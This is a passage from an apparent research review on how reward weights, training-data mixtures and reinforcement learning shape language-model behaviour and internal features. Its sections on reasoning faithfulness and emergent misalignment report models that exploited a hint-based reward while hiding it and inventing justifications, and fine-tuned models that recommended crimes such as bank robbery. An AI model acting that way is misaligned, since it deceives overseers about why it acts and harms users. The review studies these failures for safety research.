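Halving the weight from 0.10 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by only half a point but made late rises eleven times as common, from about one question in 480 to about nine. If ten late rises fell at random between two equally prone models, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The difference is therefore probably more than luck in the test, but this calculation doesn't account for differences between training runs, and Li and colleagues report no repeat runs. Even the halved penalty removed most of the late rises that occurred with no penalty.

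Doubling the weight to 0.20 made late rises slightly more common, even though the penalty is meant to discourage them. This may well be chance. The default weights gave the best result on every measure, both in this sweep and in the sweep of the other penalty. They may be the best values, but the same pattern would appear if the researchers had picked the default setting because its single run happened to come out best.

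The last column is closer to feature reliance, since a policy that uses the image should often change its answer when the image is removed. Halving the late-rise weight moved this rate only from 0.338 to 0.344, and halving the other weight moved it to 0.356. Training on correctness and format alone raised it from 0.385 to 0.579, while accuracy improved from 60.8 to 64.0. So including the penalties affected how much the model used the image far more than halving either weight did. One of the penalties applies only when the two answers match, so training partly targeted this measure. Li and colleagues describe their measures as proxies and note that similar entropy patterns do not imply the same internal mechanism.

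The penalties also helped much more on some questions than on others, which the average accuracy doesn't show. On 235 questions where the model trained without the penalties had shown neither fault, adding both penalties raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.2%. On 40 questions where that model had shown only a late rise, adding them raised accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5%.

Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, found that changing the reward weights had little overall effect on a model that checks whether a news image contradicts its caption, for example by showing the wrong country's flag. The default reward gives 0.35 of the weight to the verdict, 0.25 to the type of contradiction, 0.15 each to a description of the visual evidence and an explanation, and 0.10 to format. The researchers also trained two other versions from the same checkpoint, one with more weight on the verdict and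 type, and one with more on the description and explanation. Individual scores fluctuated, but the overall pattern was similar and no setting was best on every measure.

The weights could have little effect in this experiment. Half of the image-caption pairs are consistent, and for these the reward includes only the verdict and the format. Once the model has learned the format, only the verdict varies between answers, and GRPO's standardisation cancels the verdict's weight. Reinforcement learning also added only 4.67 and 4.11 points to the main score on the two test sets after supervised training, so even a weight that substantially changed the effect of this stage might move the final score by only a point or two. The comparison reports only output scores and gives no spread across repeated runs.

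Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026), in *MiniOpt*, changed values within one reward component instead of the weights between components. Their model, with 3 billion parameters, turns planning problems described in words into programs that solve them. The researchers compared three ways of scoring the result:

| | Original | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right answer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
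| Reward for a wrong answer | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward if the program fails to run | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Average accuracy | 59.65% | 59.36% | 57.40% |
| Policy entropy after training | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

The average gives equal weight to eight tests, one of which has only 18 problems. One extra mistake on that test lowers the average by 0.69 points, so variant A's loss of 0.29 means very little. Three such mistakes would account for most of variant B's loss of 2.25.

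The reward also plausibly explains Variant B's loss. When every answer to a problem is wrong, the original reward and Variant A both score programs that run above programs that crash, and standardisation makes the difference equal under both. Variant B gives all these answers the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them about writing code that runs. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that the reward should distinguish all three outcomes.

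Entropy fell by about 12% under variant A, while accuracy hardly changed. The two models may therefore solve about as many problems but differ in how varied their attempts are. But entropy describes output probabilities, not the computation that produces them, and the comparison again lacks a measure of how much results vary across runs.

### Why the results differ

Xu may have found large shifts where the sweeps did not because the reward components in Xu's experiments conflict more. A model that spots the wrong flag will usually also describe it correctly, so the components of the *MIC* reward mostly favour the same answers. Refusing and helping are often incompatible, particularly on ambiguous prompts like those Xu removed. The theory of optimal policies predicts jumps only where components favour different answers.

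The KL penalty may matter too, since a weaker penalty makes the optimal policy more sensitive to the reward. Xu's KL coefficient was 0.001, compared with 0.01 in *MIC* and 0.04 in *ProSR*. *MiniOpt* had no KL penalty, yet its accuracy barely changed under variant A, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

The difference between Xu's result and the sweeps may also not be real. With one run per setting, chance could have produced much of Xu's shift and hidden a modest effect in the sweeps. Each result also suits its paper, since Xu's theory predicts brittle policies and a new training method is more attractive if it doesn't need careful tuning. On this evidence, moderate changes in weights usually have little effect on average scores when the reward components mostly agree. There is much weaker evidence about what happens when they conflict, and almost none about internal features.

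### A small coefficient on length

A coefficient can look negligible only because of its units. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens. Each prompt included a target between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and the reward for an answer of $n$ tokens was

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n\rvert$$

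Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by about 3,300 lowers the reward as much as a wrong answer does. The penalty is large enough to outweigh correctness on some answers, although Xu cites it as an example of a tie-breaker.

After 700 training steps, the average length of the model's answers to mathematics problems was within about 3% of the target. Individual answers missed the target by more, with a root-mean-square error of 18%, because long and short answers offset each other in the average. Accuracy was only about 1% lower than that of the same model trained without the length term.

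The model's style of reasoning changed with the target length. Relative to length, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512, and words that introduce conclusions were two to ten times as frequent. Most words associated with exploring other approaches became rarer, though "Alternatively" became more common. A reward term that depends only on length therefore also affected how often the model wrote that it was checking its work.

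Aggarwal and Welleck compared one policy under different targets, not policies trained with different coefficients. They kept the coefficient at 0.0003 and did little tuning, so their results don't show what 0.0002 or 0.0004 would have done. They also measured the written reasoning, not internal features.

They did try a second form of the length term with the same coefficient. In this version, a correct answer earned

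$$\mathrm{clip}\big(0.0003\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

and a wrong one earned 0. A correct answer of exactly the target length earns 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens shorter earns 0.8, and one that is 1,000 tokens longer earns 0.2. After another 120 steps with this reward, the model averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests with about 720 tokens per answer, compared with 41.2% and about 760 tokens for the first version. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, but it suggests that the form of a penalty can matter even when its coefficient stays the same.

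### Rewards that carry no information

Training can change a model's reasoning even when the reward carries no information about the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. The share of answers in which the model wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, rose from 65% to more than 90%. The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

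A random reward is, on average, uncorrelated with any trait, so the simple version of the Price equation predicts no systematic change. Shao and colleagues attribute the change they observed to clipping, a part of GRPO that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 80% to 96%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. In their account, this asymmetry amplifies the model's existing tendencies. Qwen happened to be correct more often when it reasoned in code, so more code reasoning meant higher scores.

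Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derived an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. Clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but they found that this alone does not guarantee better answers. They also observed gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and suggest that stronger models are harmed less when mistakes are rewarded by chance.

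Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or no benefit in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on noisy rewards, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On problems that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. According to the review, the cause is still unsettled because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

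Part of the gain may not have required training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards*, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

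The starting model matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo 2 trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. Neither the rewards nor the quality of the answers can explain the difference.

Random rewards are a useful control for experiments on reward weights. Suppose a developer raises a length penalty and finds that the model reasons in code more often. If the model does the same under a random reward, the higher penalty may not be the cause. None of the sweeps above included this control. Random rewards can also affect one model family and not another, so a sweep on a single model is weak evidence of how sensitive other models are.

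*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers in models trained on spurious rewards and links them to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it studies the type of reward rather than the size of a reward weight.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Counts of checking words or code measure what a model writes, which may differ from what it relies on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested this in April 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The hints, some correct and some wrong, included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and metadata that contained the answer. The researchers checked that the models used the hints, then counted how often the written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out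 the hint was longer on average, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, hoping that a model that needed its written reasoning more would report its influences more often. The rate at which the model mentioned the hints it used initially rose by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%, respectively.

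In another experiment, the reward favoured wrong answers that matched a hint. This almost completely changed what the policy relied on, and the model learned to choose those answers on more than 99% of prompts. In most of the test scenarios, however, its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, so a reader would rarely have found out why it chose them. Often it made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

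Anthropic acknowledges that these tests were contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A commenter on the forum post about the work, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, likewise argues that following a hint takes so little computation that a model can do it without writing anything down. On harder tasks, a model may have to write out more of the steps it uses. So written reasoning is probably better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple preference, such as agreeing with the user. Penalising the content of written reasoning can make it less reliable, because a policy may learn to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up.

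A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. In *ProSR*, training on correctness and format alone raised the model's accuracy with blank images from 36.9% to 53.5%. Its accuracy on real images also improved, so neither that score nor a plausible written explanation would have revealed that the model had become better at answering questions about pictures it could not see.

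## Experiments that change the mixture of training data in language models

A developer can change what a policy learns by changing the training data and leaving the reward coefficients fixed. Soubki and colleagues made hints correct more often, and Xu removed 200 borderline prompts. In both cases, the trained policies behaved differently with the same reward formula. Other researchers have studied data mixtures more systematically, and one group also measured an internal feature at several mixtures, which none of the coefficient sweeps did.

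### How a share of the data acts as a weight

A share of preference data comes closest to a reward weight. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the reward for answer $y$. If a share $q$ of the comparisons favour answer A over answer B, the best-fitting policy satisfies

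$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the two answers start out equally probable and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy chooses A over B 50% of the time at $q = 0.50$, 69% at $q = 0.52$ and 92% at $q = 0.56$.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, so it involves no reward. If 52% of the examples for a prompt give answer A, the best-fitting policy gives A 52% of the time. If two kinds of examples have different prompts, such as coding tasks and health questions, the best fit to each kind does not depend on its share of the training data. The shares can still matter in practice, because both kinds of examples change the same network and training stops before the fit is perfect.

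In reinforcement learning on several tasks, the objective is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_i}\big[r_i(x,y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big]$$

where $w_i$ is the share of prompts from dataset $i$, $\mu_i$ is the distribution of its prompts and $r_i$ is its reward. The share multiplies the KL penalty along with the reward, so it does not affect the trade-offs within an answer. It affects how much of the training goes to each task. A share matters even under GRPO, whose standardisation cancels the scale of a task's rewards, because doubling the share doubles the number of updates the task contributes.

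### Preference data and expressed values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) measured how models' stances changed during training. The models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set most of the stances, often very early. In WildChat, a set of real conversations, 72.3% of the relevant answers were neutral, and a Llama 3 model trained on it became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration. In Alpaca, a synthetic set, 67% were supportive, and the same model trained on it instead became only 1 point more neutral and 15 points more supportive.

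Preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, generally moved the stances less. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets tend to take similar stances and differ mainly in style. In Price equation terms, stance covaries little with reward, so a larger share of such data should have little effect on stance. Bhatia and colleagues describe the remaining drift as minimal, but this understates some of the changes. On climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, another preference method.

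They then generated pairs of answers with opposite stances to 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO strongly amplified support for immigration, SimPO raised it by 15 points and PPO left it unchanged. A smaller KL coefficient let PPO move the stances further, as the theory of optimal policies predicts. So even when data bears on a value, its effect depends on the algorithm and the KL penalty.

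In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the mixture in much finer steps. They took survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and built 11 datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models on these datasets with five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO. If a model gives the first group's answer to $n_1$ questions and the second group's to $n_2$, its agreement score is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$.

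On questions that training had covered in different words, a modest majority in the data became a larger majority in the models' answers. This amplification occurred with all three models and all five training sequences. It was weakest in the sequences that ended with GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, agreement changed mainly as the share rose from 30% to 70%.

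Liu and colleagues found amplification even when they scored the full distribution of answers, so it did not come only from counting a model's most probable answer, which would make a 60% preference look like a 100% one. The DPO formula predicts this amplification, but it doesn't explain why SFT alone also amplified the imbalance.

The formula also fits the results of retraining models that already favoured one group. With balanced comparisons $q$ is 0.5, so the last term is zero and DPO should leave the model's preference unchanged, and it roughly did. To bring a model that chooses A 90% of the time back to 50%, B has to win 55% of the comparisons if $\beta = 0.1$ and 75% if $\beta = 0.5$. The result of a second round of SFT depended much less on the starting model. All eleven starting models reached equal agreement at some mixture between 40% and 60%, so in that range a shift of 20 points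 or less can reverse which group a model favours.

Models with similar leanings also differed in how easily their answers could be changed. Among models that sided with Republicans after two training stages, adding a fixed direction to the internal activity flipped 16% of answers if the model had been neutral after the first stage, but only 6% if it had already sided with Republicans. This hints at an internal difference between models with similar outputs. But the researchers counted any model with a Democratic agreement score below 0.4 as siding with Republicans, so the second group may simply have leaned more Republican.

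Neither study compared internal features across several mixtures of preference data, and it is possible that nobody has yet run that experiment.

### Emergent misalignment

The closest experiment used supervised data to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

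In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this with insecure code and with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples of each. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, so imitation of a misbehaving model's text is not the only cause.

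To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activity from the middle of the network. They picked the 1,000 features that became most active after fine-tuning on bad answers, then tested the effect of amplifying or suppressing each one. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less.

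They then varied the share of bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000 examples:

| | Insecure code | Subtly wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad data that raised the toxic persona feature | 5% | 5% |
| Share of bad data that produced broad misbehaviour | 75% | 25% |

With 5% bad data, the model still scored zero on the test for broad misbehaviour. So its internal activity changed at a much lower share of bad data than its answers to the test questions did. The feature became more active as that share grew, whereas misbehaviour appeared only above a threshold.

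The size of this gap depends on which outputs the researchers tested. Elsewhere in the paper, one ambiguous answer accounts for a score of 0.1%, which suggests about 1,000 answers per test. If the sweep used as many, a score of zero could still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. On a wider set of tests, the code-trained models began writing more insecure code at a share too low to make them misbehave broadly. A developer who tested the models' code could therefore have noticed a problem that general questions might have missed.

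The sweep measured how active the feature was, not how much the answers depended on it. The suppression experiments show that the fully misaligned models' answers do depend on the feature, but the researchers do not describe suppressing it in a model trained on 5% bad data. They used three seeds in their main comparison of datasets but mention no repeats for the sweep, so the thresholds are approximate.

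Going from no bad data to 5% also adds something new to training, much as switching on a reward component does. An increase from 50% to 55% would be more like a small change of weight. Wang and colleagues give some evidence on why a little bad data might be enough. Amplifying the toxic persona feature in the original model reduced its prediction error, or loss, on every set of bad advice and increased it on almost every set of good advice. Suppose a slight increase in the feature lowers the loss by $a$ on each bad example and raises it by $b$ on each good one. If $s$ is the share of bad examples, the increase pays off overall when

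$$s\,a > (1-s)\,b$$

At $s = 0.05$, $a$ has to be more than 19 times $b$. The feature rose at that share, so either it does very little harm on good answers or the network learned to activate it on only some prompts.

Internal activity and behaviour also diverged when the researchers reversed the training. They took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. Within 35 small updates, its rate of broad misbehaviour fell to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature did not return to its original level.

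The kind of bad answer mattered as well as the amount. Obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice both made the model misbehave broadly, but obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Two models can therefore fail the same test with different features active. Part of this comparison used only one seed per dataset.

### What different bad datasets have in common

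Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They looked for the attention heads (components that pass information from one token to another) behind the misbehaviour, and found considerable overlap across the three datasets. The internal effect of a mixture would be hard to predict if each dataset changed a different part of the network.

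For each fine-tuned model, they computed the average difference in internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activity moved in that direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001.

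Next, they replaced the output of each model's own top five heads with the corresponding output from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

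The heads are also partly interchangeable. When the researchers copied the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another, the copied heads affected the target model's preference for misaligned answers 59% to 119% as much, on average, as its own heads did.

Changing the subject of the bad advice therefore left much, but not all, of the mechanism in place. More than half of the medical model's misbehaviour remained after its top five heads were restored to normal. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because all three models started from the same network and Haseeb and Tahir found the heads in each using the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by a medical model. They compared only one model per subject, did not vary the shares of data in the training mixture, and tested the replacements on only nine prompts.

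Two other papers suggest that bad data mostly amplifies features that the model already has. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features in four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas became more active, and features for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any fine-tuning and argues that they are a cause of the later misbehaviour. If so, the effect of a given share of bad data depends heavily on the starting model.

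### Diluting a narrow dataset

Adding ordinary text to a narrow dataset can also greatly change a model's internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each pair on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. The averaged difference contained clear traces of the training data. For example, when they added it back to a model trained on false facts about baking, its replies to unrelated requests mentioned baking.

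The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a network can reduce its loss by always making cake-related text more likely, because the data contains no other texts on which this would increase the loss. To test this, they removed the fine-tuned models' changes along the trace direction. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

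They then kept 40,000 fine-tuning texts on false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary ones. Even the smallest addition, which lowered the share of narrow data from 100% to 91%, weakened the traces considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the level of an untrained comparison, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Two other models needed more ordinary text and lost less of what they had learned. With equal amounts of narrow and ordinary text, an AI agent that used the traces could no longer reliably identify what the models had trained on.

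A change of nine percentage points had a large internal effect here, but the case is unusual because the small share of ordinary text penalised a habit that had previously gone unpenalised. A few levels with the coin elsewhere did much the same for Langosco and colleagues' agents. Moving from 60% narrow data to 51% would probably matter less. The trace is also a constant bias, so its disappearance is weak evidence about whether the models reason differently about baking. The experiment covered three models and several false facts but had no seed baseline.

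Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad training of the kind used to produce chat models. The experiments on emergent misalignment also used narrow datasets, so they may exaggerate how visible internal changes are in ordinary training.

### The influence of single examples

The smallest possible change to a mixture is one example. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate what one example does to the relationship between internal features and refusals. They first approximate a Llama model's refusals with a linear formula based on 75 SAE features. The weights in the formula are

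$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

where $X$ contains the activation of each feature on each test prompt, $Y$ contains the log-probability that the model begins with "I can't", and $\lambda$ keeps the weights from becoming too large. They then simulate one training step on a single example and calculate how $W$ changes. Part of the change comes from $X$, because the same prompts now activate different features. The rest comes from $Y$, because the model has become more or less likely to refuse them. Output scores alone cannot separate the two.

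Some of the 200 examples studied mainly affected features other than the intended ones. Retraining without such examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on the full set. This suggests that small changes in data can have internal side effects worth measuring. But the linear formula only roughly approximates the model. It correctly classified 69.6% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 68.0%. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it scored 63.9% against a baseline of 50%.

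### Leaving out a task in reinforcement learning

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDoMoDo*, varied the balance of tasks in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small vision-language model, with GRPO on five datasets in equal shares, then repeated the training with each dataset left out in turn. These are the average scores on four tests unrelated to the training datasets:

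| Dataset left out | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | |
| COCO (finding objects) | 0.515 | +0.054 |
| LISA (locating described objects) | 0.478 | +0.017 |
| GeoQAV (geometry) | 0.489 | +0.028 |
| SAT (spatial questions) | 0.472 | +0.011 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 0.493 | +0.032 |

Leaving out any of the five datasets improved the score. This would be odd if each dataset had a separate effect, because the average of the five reduced mixtures is exactly the equal mixture. Liang and colleagues instead model the score as a quadratic function of the shares, which allows datasets to help or hinder each other. But for any quadratic function,

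$$\text{mean of the leave-one-out scores} = \tfrac{15}{16}\,(\text{score with all five}) + \tfrac{1}{16}\,(\text{mean of the single-dataset scores})$$

The single-dataset runs averaged 0.455, so the right side is 0.461. The leave-one-out runs actually averaged 0.489.

Either the datasets interact in a more complicated way or chance affected the scores. The researchers used one fixed seed and compared all five results with the same full-mixture run. If that run had scored 0.492, the quadratic model would fit these averages. Leaving out COCO would then still help, leaving out ScienceQA or GeoQAV would make almost no difference, and leaving out LISA or SAT would hurt.

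Even with more seeds, this experiment would not measure the effect of a small change in the mixture. Leaving out a dataset lowers its share from 20% to zero, raises each of the others from 20% to 25%, and removes every update that rewards that task. Without ScienceQA, for example, the score on that dataset's test fell from 0.70 to 0.43, although it was about 0.73 in each of the other four leave-one-out runs. If one share were instead lowered from 20% to 18% and the others raised to 20.5%, the policy would still train on every task, and its scores might hardly change. The study measured only scores, so it can't show whether the policies came to rely on different parts of the images.

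## What reinforcement learning changes inside language models

A small change in a reward weight can reorganise a model's reasoning only if training on the reward changes much inside the model. Several groups have compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, and most describe the internal changes as small. These findings do not show that the exact reward weights matter little, because almost none of the studies varied a reward weight, and small internal changes can have large effects on behaviour.

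### Making features comparable

To compare features between two models, a researcher has to know that feature 4,974 stands for the same thing in both. Separately trained SAEs don't allow this, because each one numbers its features arbitrarily and may divide up the activity differently. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solve the problem by training one SAE on the pooled activity of the starting model and all its later checkpoints (copies saved during training). They call the method Fixed-SAE Track. The SAE converts rescaled activity $\tilde x$ into feature activations $z$ and then tries to reconstruct the activity from them:

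$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\tilde{x} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the 32 largest of 12,288 values and sets the rest to zero. The SAE then stays fixed, so each feature is the same direction at every checkpoint. A feature's drift is its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average in the starting model.

A crosscoder compares models in a different way. As *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains, it gives each model its own encoder and decoder but describes all the models with one list of features. For models $i$ with activity $a^{(i)}$, the calculation is

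$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W^{(i)}_{\mathrm{enc}}a^{(i)} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{(i)} = W^{(i)}_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b^{(i)}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has one decoder vector per model, and the lengths of these vectors show which model's activity the feature helps to reconstruct. If the vector has length 3 in the trained model and 1 in the starting model, the feature's score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Features that the two models share equally score 0.5, and features found only in the trained model score close to 1.

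Both tools can give misleading results. When training rotates a concept's direction, a fixed SAE may show one feature fading and another growing. Crosscoders can show features as exclusive to one model when both models have them. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) attributes this error to the pressure to keep few features active. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are also not sensitive enough to recover subtle shifts after fine-tuning. Differences between models trained with similar reward weightings would probably be at least as subtle.

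### Ten features, mostly about formatting

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints between steps 0 and 600. An answer earned the reward only if it was correct and enclosed in the required markers. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layer 6, 0.017 at layer 20 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. (Each layer had its own SAE, and elsewhere the paper gives drifts as large as 0.81 at layer 27, so the trend is more informative than the sizes.)

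In Du and colleagues' experiment, about 86% of the total amplification happened before step 50, their first checkpoint after the start. Soubki and colleagues, who tracked SAE features with the Price equation, also saw most of the movement in the first few steps. Du and colleagues nonetheless describe the change as gradual, and the activations do move smoothly from one checkpoint to the next.

Most of the amplified features respond to formatting, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step or the edges of a formula, and another responds to arithmetic operators. The suppressed features respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. To test whether the amplified features affect behaviour, the researchers added their directions to the starting model's activity at layer 27, without training it. They scored the answers strictly, requiring the markers, and leniently,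 accepting any correct answer:

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with features added | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so the untrained model with added features beat the trained one by only two problems on strict accuracy. That result also came from the best of four strengths, and at the highest strength, strict accuracy fell to zero. Still, adding the features reproduced most of the effect of this short training run, while adding random directions did not.

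The reward probably explains why formatting dominated. The starting model already reached the right answer on 27.5% of problems but rarely used the markers, so adding them was the quickest way to increase its reward. In Price equation terms, formatting had a high covariance with reward. A reward that accepted any correct answer, with or without markers, would have removed that incentive and might have changed other features. Du and colleagues varied the algorithm and the problems but not the reward, so their results don't show how far the list of ten features depends on the reward.

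The other runs used REINFORCE and RLOO, two simpler algorithms, and a stronger configuration of GRPO. Across all features, drift had an average rank correlation of 0.42 between pairs of runs, and every pair correlated positively. The runs overlapped more in the features they suppressed than in those they amplified. Of the features on either GRPO's or REINFORCE's list of most suppressed features, 61% were on both, compared with 28% for the most amplified. The paper gives no comparable figure for two runs that differ only in their random seed, so it is unclear whether the 0.42 reflects the choice of algorithm or ordinary variation between runs.

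### Longer training and arithmetic

Longer training improved accuracy as well as formatting. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model in the same test, and 98% of answers had the markers. If this test also had 120 problems, chance alone would produce a gap in lenient accuracy at least this large about 8% of the time.

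Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Deleting them lowered the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while deleting a set of formatting features changed it by only 0.008. Holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the starting model raised its accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from training. These features stayed active while the trained model wrote, but faded in the starting model. The drift measure can miss this kind of change because it compares activity at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The SAE also leaves about half of the variance in the model's activity unexplained.

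Even so, training mostly seems to have made existing abilities more reliable. In a related model, the researchers took 29 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. But whether training only improves reliability may depend on the reward. In a controlled sequence-generation task, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) confirms that a sparse reward can't teach a behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, and shows that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can. So the small changes that researchers find under right-or-wrong rewards may not carry over to rewards that score many aspects of an answer.

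### Supervised training, reinforcement and preferences

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare two ways of training the same model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised training, the model imitated a larger model's worked solutions, while in reinforcement learning it earned a reward for correct final answers. They made this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and later with a Llama model.

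Supervised training produced many features that belong almost entirely to the trained model (scores above 0.8). Reinforcement learning produced very few, even though its KL coefficient was zero. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to the type of training, but their supervised runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher ($5\times10^{-5}$ versus $10^{-6}$), which could account for part of the difference.
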